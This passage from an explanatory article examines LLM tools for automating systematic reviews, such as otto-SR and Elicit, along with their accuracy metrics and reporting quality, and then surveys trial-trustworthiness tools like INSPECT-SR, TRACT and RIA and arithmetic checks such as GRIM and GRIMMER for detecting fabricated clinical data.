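In the last phase, otto-SR reproduced and updated a whole issue of Cochrane reviews. Cao gives the time as two days, compared with about 12 years of work for one person, in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference summary that shares the preprint's title. It is unclear whether the two days include the human checks. Otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review. In the new meta-analyses, results became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

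The project's summary page presents these results as evidence that language models can update reviews "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance". The preprint's revised abstract uses neither term. According to the abstract, two people reviewed every discrepancy, and the meta-analyses used screening and extraction results verified in the same way. The three changes in significance therefore came from both software and human reviewers, and they do not show what results otto-SR would have produced alone.

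Reviewing discrepancies is a sensible way to find missed studies and copying errors. It works poorly for finding false trials because a fabricated trial creates no discrepancy when both the original review and otto-SR include it.

A wider search can make a meta-analysis significant by adding good evidence that the original authors missed, but it may also do so by adding false trials like Harbour. Readers can tell which happened only if someone has examined the added trials. Neither the preprint's abstract nor the conference summary mentions a retraction check or an integrity assessment of the 114 studies, and the workflow on the project's page goes from screening to extraction to analysis. Abstracts leave out a great deal, so the team may have made such checks, but a doctor who reads these accounts has no grounds for assuming it did.

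### Why copying a false number scores as a success

Kataoka and colleagues define their scoring precisely enough to apply it to the Harbour trial. They count a required value as correct if it matches the reference, wrong if the model enters something else, and missing if the model enters nothing. Sensitivity is the correct share of the required values:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{wrong} + \text{missing}}$$

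A meta-analysis of deaths needs four numbers from the Harbour report: 10, 100, 25 and 100. A model that copies them has a sensitivity of 100%. A pipeline that left the cells blank because the trial looked false would get 0%. If a programmer had swapped the drug and placebo codes, a model that somehow worked out the true death counts would get 50%, because only the group sizes would match the paper.

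The same thing happens in screening. If an earlier review included Harbour among its 20 trials, a program that accepts all 20 has a sensitivity of 100%, while one that rejects only Harbour, as a fabrication, has a sensitivity of 95%.

These scores are sound measures of copying and matching, but a developer who uses them alone to improve a pipeline has no reason to make it check whether a trial is trustworthy, and a small reason not to. The US National Academies' slides *Systematic Reviews and Corrections and Retractions* call systematic reviews a "fake data to patient care pipeline" because reviewers try to find every study on a topic. Better screening and more accurate copying do not keep fake data out of a review.

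Elicit links every value it extracts to the passage, table or figure it came from, and a reviewer can open the source with one click. This makes it much easier to catch numbers the model made up, but it does not help reviewers detect data fabricated in the trial itself, because those numbers match the source.

### Independent tests of extraction

Other evaluations have mostly found lower accuracy than otto-SR's 93%, particularly for numbers. Kataoka and colleagues built a system that extracts data without human help. They developed its prompts on 290 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, then tested it on five trials from an updated search. OpenAI's o3 was 81.7% accurate for text, such as the country or study design, and 74.2% accurate for numbers. The older GPT-4o was 68.8% accurate for text and 60.4% for numbers.

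o3 filled in 92.9% of the cells that required a number, but only 73.0% of the required cells had the correct value. Out of every 100 required numbers, about 20 were wrong and 7 were missing. Wrong numbers are more dangerous than missing ones because a blank cell prompts someone to check the paper. These results are rough because the test covered only five trials and the scoring accepted only exact matches. Kataoka and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their system could not yet replace people for extracting numerical data.

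How GPT-4o was asked for the data also made a large difference to its accuracy. On ten psoriasis trials from an earlier study, it was 84.4% accurate when asked for everything at once, and 96.3% accurate when asked for four items at a time and then again for any it had left blank. It got the number of participants analysed right in two of the ten trials with the first method and in nine with the second.

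On the numerical data from the insomnia trials, the same change cut accuracy from 72.3% to 54.9%. When Kataoka and colleagues kept asking about cells that should have stayed empty, GPT-4o filled in nearly all of them. The psoriasis trials had few such cells, so the problem barely showed. A tool's reported 96% accuracy in data extraction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the right answer was to leave the cell blank.

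*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o mini on trials in hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. Most of what the models extracted was right, but they left out important information. A reviewer using them would need to search the papers for what was missing, whereas a reviewer using o3 in the insomnia test would need to check every number it had entered.

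Some very high scores come from easier tasks. A recent study of infectious disease reviews reported 100% accuracy with o3. *Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”* (Challener and O’Horo, 2026) points out that the software read only the first 10,000 characters of each article and filled in seven fields such as theme, time and place, none of which required an effect estimate or a number of participants. Elicit's advertised accuracy of 96% likewise covers methods, participants and interventions, not the outcome figures that a meta-analysis pools. The company also cites a randomised trial in which 1.0% of Elicit's answers were made up, about the same as for experienced reviewers.

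*Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 earlier comparisons of AI with people, most of them using versions of ChatGPT or Claude that are now several generations old. The median error rate in extraction was 14% (range 4% to 31%). In screening, the models wrongly excluded a median of 28% of the relevant studies. Otto-SR's rates were much lower, at 7% for extraction and 3% for screening. Better models are probably the main reason, but the reviews and prompts also differed.

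#### Combining models and people

Using two models together can reduce errors. According to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, single models extract about 80% of data correctly. When GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted the same items, the answers they agreed on were 94% accurate, and the share of made-up answers fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%. The 94% excludes the items they disagreed on, which a person has to settle.

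In screening, a team can keep any paper that either a person or a model would keep. Based on the error rates in the otto-SR test, the two together would miss about 0.6% of eligible studies if their mistakes were unrelated. The true figure would be higher because some mistakes overlap, as when a badly written abstract misleads both. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* cites large evaluations in which such combinations found more studies, though the benefit varied with the review and the rule for combining decisions.

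*Artificial intelligence assisted data extraction* comes closest to the way a review team would use these tools. The study took place within six ongoing reviews and covered 9,341 data elements. Claude extracted the data and a person verified them, and blinded adjudicators compared the results with extraction by people alone. A comparison of this kind produced the accuracies quoted earlier, 91% with a model's help and 89% without it, a much smaller advantage than otto-SR had over its human researchers.

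### How well these studies report their methods

Suppose a researcher tests a prompt on 100 papers and rewrites it to avoid the mistakes it made. The score on those 100 papers will rise even if the new prompt works no better on any others. To avoid a misleading score, researchers can set aside separate papers and test the prompt on them only after it is final.

In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies containing 440 separate tests. The studies' researchers reported locking the test set before refining the prompt in only one of those tests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the studies scored 0.52 on average for completeness of reporting, but only 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about the protocol.

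Missing details do not prove that the tests were badly run, and Lai and colleagues rated 61% of their assessments as low risk. But Clark and colleagues found that many of the researchers in their smaller set already knew the right answers when they ran the test, or had adjusted their prompts to get the best performance. Accuracy on a new review is therefore likely to be somewhat lower than the published figures.

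In 65% of the tests that Lai and colleagues examined, authors claimed that the model outperformed a comparator. In 48%, they claimed that it was ready for practical use, nearly always with qualifications. Cao co-wrote the paper, so these criticisms do not come only from sceptics of automation.

Tests on published reviews can also mislead, because the reviews may be in the model's training data and the model may recall which trials they included. Kataoka and colleagues guarded against this by developing their system on a review from January 2024, three months after GPT-4o's training data ended. Tests on Cochrane reviews need a similar precaution.

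Most of the research measures the tools' accuracy outside normal working conditions. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) covers 222 studies of 65 tools. Only nine (4%) measured time or workload, and only one was a randomised trial. Few tested a tool in a real review, which Tahmasebi and colleagues are now doing in the CESAR study.

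Cochrane has had to choose tools based on this evidence. It received 48 submissions and shortlisted nine tools, including otto-SR, according to another set of slides from the National Academies. Laser AI and Nested Knowledge ranked highest. The criteria listed on the slides include validation, data protection, technical feasibility and agreement with RAISE, an initiative on the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis. The listed criteria do not include how a tool handles retracted or problematic trials.

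### Which errors fall and which remain

Language models are best at reducing lapses of attention, such as when a tired reviewer discards an eligible abstract or copies a number from the wrong row. The evidence that they work well is stronger for screening than for extracting numbers. A person should still verify every number that enters a pooled result. At four numbers for each of otto-SR's 114 studies, that would mean checking 456 numbers, which is much less work than screening 146,276 records.

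A screening model cannot recover a trial that the search missed. Search tools also seem to have improved. The early chatbots that Clark and colleagues reviewed missed a median of 91% of the relevant studies, whereas Elicit reports that a single search with its current tool retrieves 95% of the studies included in 888 Cochrane reviews. However, that figure covers only studies that the Cochrane reviewers had found and accepted.

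Language models carry errors in the trial reports into the review, as people do when they only screen and copy. But a team that saves months of screening could spend a few weeks checking the registration and ethics approval of each included trial and asking its authors for the participant data.

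## Assessing whether a trial can be trusted

Reviewers have rated risk of bias with standard tools for years, but until recently they had no agreed way to judge whether a trial took place as reported. *Trustworthiness assessment of published clinical trials* (Alfirevic and Weeks, 2024) collected 284 questions that researchers had proposed for this purpose in 41 publications. Wilkinson and colleagues developed INSPECT-SR, a tool with only 21 checks. *The BMJ* published it in September 2026, and Cochrane has endorsed it for use in its own reviews, according to Cochrane's *New tool helps researchers spot problematic trials before they distort evidence*.

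A reviewer answers each check with yes, no, unclear or not applicable, and a yes points to a possible problem. The checks require the published report, the trial's registration and any related documents, but not the participant data. Wilkinson and colleagues advise reviewers to assess every eligible trial this way before rating its risk of bias or extracting its results, so that nobody spends time on a trial the review will leave out. Two people should work independently and then agree on a verdict, and it helps if at least one of them knows the subject.

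### Notices and the team's other work

The first of the tool's four domains has three checks. The reviewer searches for retractions, searches for expressions of concern or similar notices, and looks up the authors' other papers, usually by entering their names in the Retraction Watch database.

This third check would have flagged Boldt's seven starch trials in 2013, when journals had announced retractions of many of his other papers but not of these. A name match still needs care, because two researchers may share a name and because teams sometimes retract their own work after finding an honest mistake. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)*, which presents a similar tool, treats a retraction that the authors requested as less worrying than one that a journal imposed.

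### Ethics approval, registration and feasibility

The second domain has five checks on how the team ran the trial. To check ethics approval, the reviewer looks for the committee's name and a reference number, and can then confirm that the committee exists. Missing details are common and prove little on their own. Weibel and colleagues assessed 206 trials of Covid-19 drugs and could not determine whether 62 of them had ethics approval. CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials, did not require authors to report ethics approval.

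The reviewer next checks the trial's registration. A team should enter its plan in a public registry before it enrols the first participant. If it registers later, it can write the plan to fit the results. The reviewer compares the registration date with the start of recruitment, then checks the paper against the registered plan for changes in the main outcome, the number of participants, the dates or the control treatment. TRACT's guidance counts an unexplained difference of more than 15% between the planned and actual number of participants as a major concern. According to the guidance, this comparison is useless for a trial registered after recruitment ended, since the team already knew how many people had taken part.

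A reviewer can roughly estimate how long a trial's recruitment should have taken. Suppose the Harbour report names one district hospital and gives a recruitment period of four months for its 200 patients. If similar hospitals each admit about 300 people a year with severe pneumonia, half of them meet the trial's criteria and half of those agree to take part, the hospital would enrol 75 a year and need about 32 months to reach 200. The author may have an explanation, such as an epidemic that winter or a second hospital left out of the paper, so the next step is to ask.

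The last check in this domain is whether the team could have carried out the study with the staff, money and equipment it had. *INSPECT-SR Guidance*, the tool's online manual, words this check slightly more broadly than the 2025 preprint, to cover any doubt about whether the study was practicable. Boldt's albumin study is a clear case, because the hospital had not supplied albumin for heart surgery for years. TRACT's guidance gives a subtler example, a trial that compares two drugs given by different routes, such as a tablet and an injection, with a single placebo. A patient who gets only a tablet knows it isn't the injection, so the blinding the paper describes could not have worked.

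### Copied text and figures

The third domain has two checks. One covers duplicated text or tables and passages that don't fit the study, such as a reference to pregnant participants in a trial of prostate surgery. The other covers altered or reused figures.

*Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* (Mol, Bordewijk and colleagues, 2024) describes how such copying was found. A review of iron treatments for anaemia in pregnancy turned up two separate trials with duplicated tables of participants' baseline characteristics and of results. The trials had only one author in common, and the discovery led the team to examine 14 trials by one researcher. Reviewers who read all the trials on a topic can find copies of this kind, but without software to compare tables, they are unlikely to notice one taken from a paper on another subject.

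### Results

The fourth domain has 11 checks on the reported results. Some require calculation, but a careful reader can do several of them without any.

| Check | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| Data conflict with the eligibility criteria | A trial of people over 60 includes someone aged 45 |
| Group sizes are implausible for the method of allocation | Independent coin tosses produce equal groups at all 12 hospitals |
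| Baseline data are implausible | The men in the trial have an average height of 140 cm |
| Figures, tables and text disagree | The abstract gives 10 deaths and the table gives 12 |
| Losses to follow-up are implausible | Nobody drops out of a year-long diet trial |
| Numbers of participants are inconsistent | Of 200 people, 20 drop out before the final visit and 190 attend it |
| Outcomes or effects are implausible | A vitamin prevents nine deaths in ten |
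| Means or variances are impossible for whole-number data | No set of whole-number scores could give the reported average |
| Statistical results contain errors | The p-value does not match the death counts |
| The data imply some other contradiction | More women have an ongoing pregnancy than ever had a confirmed one |
| Publications about the trial disagree | A conference abstract describes a placebo and the paper describes usual care |

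Whether a feature of a trial is suspicious depends on context. The Harbour report describes complete follow-up, which would be odd in a year-long trial of outpatients but is quite possible for deaths within 28 days among people in hospital.

### From the checks to a verdict

The reviewer rates each domain as "no concerns", "some concerns" or "serious concerns". INSPECT-SR has no scoring formula, so three yes answers do not automatically make a serious concern, and one may be enough, as a retraction usually is. The overall verdict should normally be at least as severe as the worst domain, and "some concerns" in several domains can add up to "serious concerns" overall. A reviewer who reaches "serious concerns" at any point can stop the assessment but must write down the reasons.

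Slides by Jack Wilkinson for the National Academies apply a draft of the tool to a real trial that measured Apgar scores, which rate a newborn's condition. The journal had retracted the paper, and its senior author had more than 50 notices in the Retraction Watch database. The paper and the trial's registration gave different recruitment dates and different descriptions of the control treatment. Apgar scores are whole numbers, and some of the reported averages were impossible for groups of that size. Across several outcomes, the results were almost identical to those of another trial by the same team. The verdict was "serious concerns", which the evidence would have justified even without the retraction.

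Wilkinson and colleagues think the tool might have stopped a British guideline from relying on a trial of the Fetal Pillow, an inflatable device that raises the baby's head during a caesarean. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence reversed its recommendation after the journal retracted the trial. Statistical anomalies had been visible in the trial report all along, some in the abstract.

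The tool's verdicts cannot prove that a trial with "serious concerns" was fraudulent or that one with "no concerns" took place. If the Harbour author had registered the trial in advance, claimed a three-year recruitment period and avoided arithmetic errors, the published report might have passed every check. Forgers can also read the tool's guidance, but Wilkinson and colleagues expect it to catch and deter many more fake trials than it helps to create, since most fabricators have so far assumed that nobody would check. They want further research on whether people could use language models to get round the tool.

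### How the developers chose the 21 checks

The INSPECT-SR team tried 72 checks on 95 trials from 50 Cochrane reviews to find out which checks were practical. The assessors knew how to evaluate trials but did not need experience of investigating misconduct, because the team wanted to see how ordinary reviewers would manage. One person assessed each trial and another checked the work. For 23 of the 50 reviews, the assessor had little or no familiarity with the topic.

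The assessors had some concerns about the authenticity of 24 of the 95 trials (25%), serious concerns about 6 (6%), and none about 60. They gave no clear answer for the other five. Assessment took more than three hours for 42% of the trials, between 90 minutes and three hours for 31%, and less than 90 minutes for only 26%.

Some of the checks were too easy to fail, so they couldn't do much to identify the false trials. In 81% of the trials the data were not publicly available, in 69% the paper did not say what each author had contributed, and in 56% the trial did not clearly pass the check for prospective registration. The final tool has no check on public data or authors' contributions, but it kept the check on registration. Assessors had concerns more often about trials that lacked prospective registration, although this may only be because the missing registration made them suspicious.

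Other checks were usually infeasible. One tests whether dropouts across an author's trials follow a pattern that chance would produce. This requires collecting all of that author's trials, which assessors judged infeasible for 84% of the trials they assessed.

The team also warned that assessors had misread some of the statistical checks. The assessors marked about a fifth of the trials as having wrong or possibly wrong statistical test results. But papers report rounded averages, and recalculating a p-value from them gives a slightly different answer even when the original is correct. In 28% of trials, the assessors questioned how much the spread of the baseline measurements differed between the groups. The test they used gives too many false alarms when measurements are skewed, as many medical measurements are. Some of the concerns about authenticity may therefore have been unfair, so the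 25% and 6% are not reliable estimates of how many trials are false.

Removing every trial that raised concerns would have left 11 of the 50 meta-analyses (22%) with no trials. That figure is a misleading guide to other reviews because the team, to limit the work, had chosen only analyses with five trials or fewer. More than half contained a single trial, so removing one doubtful trial often left none. The same choice may have made the effect on results look smaller than it is, since the team could measure a change only where at least one trial remained.

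Concerns about authenticity had no clear relation to risk of bias. The only statistically significant link was the opposite of what would be expected. Concerns were more common in trials that Cochrane's reviewers had rated at low or unclear risk of bias from the people enrolling participants foreseeing the next assignment than in trials rated at high risk. This comparison used the older version of Cochrane's tool because only 10 of the reviews had used RoB 2. Weibel and colleagues, most of whose reviews did use RoB 2, found a similar result. Among the trials that passed their integrity assessment, 23.0% were at high risk of bias, compared with 21.4% of those that did not pass. The INSPECT-SR team also looked for a link with GRADE ratings, but its estimate was too imprecise to be useful.

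After this test run, the team put a refined list of 69 checks to a Delphi survey, in which experts score each item, see how the others scored it and then score it again. A check qualified if at least 80% of the 134 people who completed the second round rated its usefulness at least 7 out of 9. Twenty-nine checks qualified, and a series of meetings reduced them to 21.

Forty people then tested the draft tool, mostly on a few trials each. Assessing a trial took a median of 45 minutes, and half of the assessments took between 27 and 74 minutes. Of the testers, 93% thought their own judgements were reasonable, which is weak evidence of accuracy. Wilkinson and colleagues do not report how often two testers reached the same verdict on the same trial.

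If each reviewer spent 45 minutes per study, two reviewers would need about 170 hours between them to assess the 114 studies that otto-SR found for its 12 Cochrane reviews. Settling disagreements and writing to the trials' authors would take more time.

### Other tools for assessing integrity

Several other tools include many of the same checks. They differ mainly in what the reviewer needs to use them and how strictly they treat missing information.

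| Tool | Purpose | What the reviewer needs | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSPECT-SR | Judging trials for a systematic review | Paper, registration and related documents | Median of 45 minutes |
| TRACT | Quick screening by editors and reviewers, to decide which trials need investigation | Paper and registration | Varies, with no published average |
| Cochrane Pregnancy and Childbirth's screening tool | Deciding which trials a Cochrane review can include | Paper, registration and often the authors' replies | At least three months if the authors must reply |
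| Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) | Checking that drug trials meet basic research standards | Paper, registration, ethics details and often the authors' replies | 21 to 27 minutes, plus time for queries and disagreements |
| IPD Integrity Tool | Finding problems in the data themselves | Individual participant data as well as the paper | Software does some of the checks |

The TRACT checklist has 19 items in seven domains. Its developers intended it for triage. If most items are rated as major concerns, they advise investigating the trial further and asking for the original data. They set no score at which a trial fails, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated TRACT.

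Weeks and colleagues used the Cochrane Pregnancy and Childbirth tool for the review of nutrition trials described earlier. The tool has four domains: governance, baseline characteristics, feasibility and results. One researcher assessed all 374 trials and consulted a colleague about the difficult ones. Two-thirds passed at the first attempt. The correspondence was slow because the team wrote to authors individually and gave them at least three months to answer.

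Reviewers using RIA assess six domains in a fixed order and stop if a trial fails one: retraction, registration, ethics, authorship, plausibility of the methods and plausibility of the results. RIA's developers first used it in Cochrane's ivermectin review, where they excluded more than 40% of the trials, mostly for lack of prospective registration. In the larger Covid-19 study, 51 of the 59 exclusions were for registration problems and the other eight for retraction. Weibel and colleagues excluded no trial for implausible methods or results, though they left some undecided on those grounds.

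*Development of the Individual Participant Data (IPD) Integrity Tool* (Hunter, Aberoumand and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that some problems show up only in participants' individual records. Carlisle's results at *Anaesthesia* support this, since he found false data far more often when he had the spreadsheet, although he had not chosen those trials at random. The tool has 31 items, 13 about the study and 18 about the data. Its developers piloted it on 73 trials and ran a preliminary accuracy test on 13 datasets, some with known problems and some without. It might expose the carefully written version of the Harbour trial, but only if the author handed over the spreadsheet.

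#### How well assessors agree

No published study appears to have applied several of these tools to the same trials and compared the results. The best evidence on consistency comes from RIA. A beginner and a more experienced person assessed each of the 206 Covid-19 trials. The table gives their agreement as a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| RIA domain | Weighted kappa | Trials on which the assessors disagreed |
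|---|---|---|
| Retraction | 0.75 | 5% |
| Registration | 0.53 | 37% |
| Ethics approval | 0.23 | 39% |
| Authorship | 0.52 | 8% |
| Plausibility of methods | 0.31 | 35% |
| Plausibility of results | 0.12 | 49% |
| Overall verdict | 0.50 | 31% |

The assessors agreed least about the plausibility of the results, the domain most directly concerned with invented data. Even on registration, which mostly involves comparing dates, they disagreed about more than a third of the trials. The beginners cleared 8 trials and the experienced assessors cleared 39. After a senior reviewer checked the ratings and some authors answered questions, the final number was 57. A team that gives this job to its most junior member is therefore likely to reject or suspend many trials that an expert would accept.

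The figures for TRACT are rougher. In a pilot, users of an early version gave the same yes-or-no answer 65% of the time. Two people answering by coin toss would agree 50% of the time.

Review teams also use different rules to turn TRACT's ratings into verdicts, so the same trial could pass in one review and fail in another. *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)* (2026) failed any trial with a major concern in even one domain, and all 14 trials without participant data failed. *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction* gave each trial a total score and passed those with 8 or less, a threshold it called "arbitrary". *Misoprostol Versus Oxytocin for the Prevention of Postpartum Haemorrhage* sorted trials into low, moderate and high risk and trusted only the low-risk group.

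The fertility review also shows why tools are hard to compare when they are applied to different trials. Of the eight trials that supplied participant data, seven passed the IPD Integrity Tool, while none of the 14 assessed with TRACT passed. Teams with sound data may be more willing to share them, or TRACT may have been the stricter test. The one trial that failed the IPD Integrity Tool did so because of a history of retractions, which a reviewer could have found without the participant data.

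Comparing the tools' verdicts with journals' retractions would not show which tool is right. Wilkinson and colleagues advise against this comparison because many false trials are never retracted, so a tool that correctly flagged one would appear to be wrong. Weeks and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever have a definitive list of false trials to test the tools against.

### Fairness to older trials and poorer hospitals

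All these tools rely partly on paperwork that some genuine trials don't have. The objection is that reviewers may exclude trials because they are old or poorly funded, rather than because anyone has reason to doubt the data.

A trial's age is the easier problem to deal with. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* (2025) dates the international requirement for prospective registration to 2004 and 2005, so it would be unfair to expect it of a trial from 1995. Weeks and colleagues relaxed their criteria for older trials. They did not require registration or ethics details from trials before 2010, and for those before 1990 they also accepted vague accounts of randomisation and dropouts. They judged trials from before 1980 on whatever information was available. TRACT's guidance is stricter. Its registration item is meant for trials that began after 2010,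 but its example of "some concerns" is a trial that began earlier.

Even with these allowances, most of the trials in some reviews do not pass. In *Intratympanic gentamicin for Ménière's disease*, a Cochrane review on an inner-ear disorder that causes attacks of vertigo, only one of the included trials passed the Pregnancy and Childbirth tool without concerns. Reports of the others gave too little information about participants for the reviewers to judge whether the randomisation had worked. For *Positive pressure therapy for Ménière's disease*, the reviewers wrote to the trialists responsible for the doubtful trials, who either did not reply or no longer had access to their original data. Missing information of this kind does not suggest that the trials were false.

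None of the three trials in the review *Non‐pharmacological interventions for prophylaxis of vestibular migraine* passed. One of them had assigned patients to the two groups alternately, which is a flaw because staff can tell which treatment comes next. But the risk-of-bias assessment already covers this flaw, and the trial's investigators had reported it openly.

The problem of resources is harder to solve with a cut-off date. Under TRACT, three or fewer authors is a warning sign, and according to the guidance, a large trial should have a statistician and the support of a trials unit. A doctor in a small hospital may have neither. Weibel and colleagues found that trials without prospective registration were more often small and confined to one centre. In their sample, the single-centre trials came most often from Iran, India, Brazil and Egypt, so a strict rule on registration probably affects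 teams in countries like these most. The recruitment check can also mislead a reviewer who doesn't know the setting, since a crowded public hospital in a large city may enrol patients much faster than a European reviewer would expect.

Wilkinson and colleagues reply that having no standard method is worse, because reviewers then decide for themselves which trials to investigate and may suspect some because of the author's country or reputation. Applying the same checks to every trial and publishing the reasons for each decision at least lets others see and challenge the decisions. In their guidance, they also caution against the common practice of marking a trial down because it recruited fewer people than planned. Honest trials often miss their recruitment targets, and someone fabricating a trial can invent as many patients as planned.

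Weeks and colleagues argue that researchers should have to show that their work is trustworthy, because patients suffer when reviewers give a false trial the benefit of the doubt. They also point out that, leaving aside three trials with retractions or expressions of concern, 63 of the 90 trials they set aside had problems in more than one domain. The other 27 had a problem in only one, usually incomplete information. This is some reassurance that they did not remove most of the trials over one missing document, but it is not conclusive, because a small, poorly funded trial may well have several kinds of paperwork missing at once.

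The right to reply reduces the unfairness, but only for authors who can be reached. Weeks and colleagues heard back about 43 of the 125 trials they had questions about, and 35 of the 43 then passed. Weibel and colleagues gave authors two weeks, then sent a reminder and allowed another seven days. They got 35 replies to 165 queries, and most of the replies settled the question. Authors with good answers are probably more likely to write back, so false trials may be more common among those whose authors don't reply. But some of these authors will have retired, moved or died, and reviewers can't tell from the lack of a reply which ones forged their data.

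Weibel and colleagues consider it an open question whether reviews should exclude trials for missing registration. A review team can make its own decision easier to judge by recording evidence against the data, such as an impossible average or a copied table, separately from problems that only prevent it from verifying the trial, such as a missing ethics number or an unanswered email.

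## Testing a trial's numbers for impossible or implausible values

Simple arithmetic can sometimes prove that a published number is wrong. Some values are impossible because no group of patients could have produced them. Others are only unlikely, and will occasionally occur by chance in an honestly conducted trial. Even an impossible value shows only that the report contains an error, not that anyone cheated. Most of the checks below belong to the results domain of INSPECT-SR. They need only the published paper, except for those on participants' records.

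### Averages that no data could give

Suppose 28 patients rate their pain as a whole number from 0 to 10. Their ratings add up to a whole number, so the average must be a whole number divided by 28. A total of 97 gives 3.46 and a total of 98 gives 3.50, so a reported average of 3.47 is wrong. Nick Brown and James Heathers devised this check and called it GRIM, for granularity-related inconsistency of means.

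In general, an average M printed to D decimal places may have been rounded by up to half a unit in the last place. For n participants, the total must therefore satisfy:

$$n\,(M - 0.5 \times 10^{-D}) \;\le\; \text{total} \;<\; n\,(M + 0.5 \times 10^{-D})$$

For the pain ratings, the total would have to lie between 97.02 and 97.30. No whole number falls in that range, so the average fails the test.

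The range of totals consistent with a reported average widens as the number of participants grows. For an average given to two decimal places, the range is n/100 wide, so with 100 or more participants it always contains a whole number and every average passes. GRIM would catch about 72% of averages made up at random for 28 people, but only 10% for 90 people. Rebecka Klang and Louise Olsson examined 568 trials from across medicine in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*. The median trial had 102 participants. If they were split into two equal groups, GRIM would catch about half of the invented averages.

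GRIM also works on percentages, including in larger trials. A percentage with one decimal place is a proportion with three, so the check can still detect some errors with up to 1,000 participants. In a group of 87, for example, 10 deaths would be 11.5% and 11 would be 12.6%, so a reported death rate of 12.1% is impossible.

*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes how the check goes wrong. The original values must be whole numbers, which rules out many measurements of time and some of age, which investigators may calculate from the date of birth. The reader must also know how many people contributed to the average being checked, which may be fewer than the trial enrolled. A missing zero can also change the result, because with 16 participants an average of 3.4 is possible but 3.40 is not.

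GRIM needs a larger divisor for scores made from several questions. After two psychologists reported that men can smell women's sexual arousal, a critic used GRIM and found several impossible averages. The psychologists replied that each score combined two or three ratings, so the divisor should have been two or three times the number of participants. With that change, some of the averages became possible.

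Other failures depend on how the software rounds. A trial of relaxation for people with cancer had 40 patients in each group and reported an average of 5.67 on a whole-number scale. A total score of 227 gives an average of exactly 5.675, which normally rounds up to 5.68, so 5.67 fails the test. But a program that rounds halves down would print 5.67. The journal later retracted the trial over concerns about its data and p-values, though this average alone would have been weak evidence.

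GRIM failures are common. According to Aurélien Allard, Brown and Heathers found at least one impossible average in 36 of the 71 psychology papers they could test. Mistakes by many teams are a much more likely explanation than half the teams inventing their data.

### Impossible standard deviations

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely values spread around their average. Jordan Anaya extended GRIM to standard deviations in a test called GRIMMER, and Allard found a simpler way to do it. If every value is a whole number, so is the sum of the squared values, and a reader can work out that sum from the published figures:

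$$\sum x^2 = (n-1)\,SD^2 + \frac{\left(\sum x\right)^2}{n}$$

Allard's example comes from the investigation of the food researcher Brian Wansink. Eighteen people rated how guilty they felt about the amount they had eaten. Their ratings had an average of 3.44 and an SD of 2.47. The average passes GRIM, because 18 ratings that total 62 have an average of 3.44. Before rounding, the SD lay between 2.465 and 2.475, so the sum of the squared ratings must lie between 316.9 and 317.7. The only whole number in that range is 317.

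The total of a set of whole numbers and the sum of their squares must be both odd or both even, because odd numbers have odd squares and even numbers have even squares. Here the total is 62 and the sum of squares is 317, so the reported SD is impossible. The nearest possible values are 2.45 and 2.48.

Allard simulated 100,000 genuine sets of whole numbers, and all of them passed. He also tried about 11 million combinations of average, SD and sample size, with samples of 5 to 50. GRIM ruled out 76%, and the check on the SD ruled out another 12%, half of the remainder.

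scrutiny's *GRIMMER basics*, the guide to a free software package, adds a further rule. The sum of squares cannot be smaller than the total allows. For example, the most even way for 11 whole numbers to add up to 40 is seven 4s and four 3s, so their squares must add up to at least 148.

This check is also weaker for larger trials. For an SD printed to two decimal places, the range for the sum of squares is 0.02 × (n − 1) × SD wide. Once the width reaches 2, which happens at 41 participants for an SD of 2.5, the range always contains both an odd and an even number. The check has the same requirements as GRIM and is more sensitive to rounding. It also assumes that the software calculated the SD by dividing by n − 1, as most programs do, and not by n.

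### Recalculating a p-value

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. A reader can recalculate it for two averages from the group sizes, averages and SDs. Dividing the difference between the averages by its standard error gives a figure called t:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{(n_1 - 1)\,SD_1^2 + (n_2 - 1)\,SD_2^2}{n_1 + n_2 - 2}$$

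Suppose two groups of 50 have averages of 5.1 and 4.8, both with an SD of 0.9. Then t is 1.67, which any statistics program converts to a p-value of 0.10. A reported p-value of 0.03 could still be correct, because the averages and SDs are rounded. The unrounded difference could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 and the SDs anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, so the p-value could lie between about 0.02 and 0.30. A reported value of 0.001 would be wrong for this test.

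The p-value also depends on the test. For the Harbour trial's deaths, 10 of 100 versus 25 of 100, the standard chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.005. The same test with a common correction for small samples gives 0.009, and a paper could properly report either. Researchers may also have adjusted for age or used a test designed for skewed data, and then the simple formula doesn't apply.

The check is more precise when the paper also reports the test statistic. In an example from bayesma, a package that runs several of these checks in the statistics language R, a chi-squared value of 3.84 is reported with a p-value of 0.004. For a comparison of two proportions, 3.84 corresponds to a p-value of 0.050, so at least one figure is wrong. Barnett (2023), in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, cites an automated search that found large errors in up to 5% of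 published p-values and confidence intervals.

### Participant counts and group sizes

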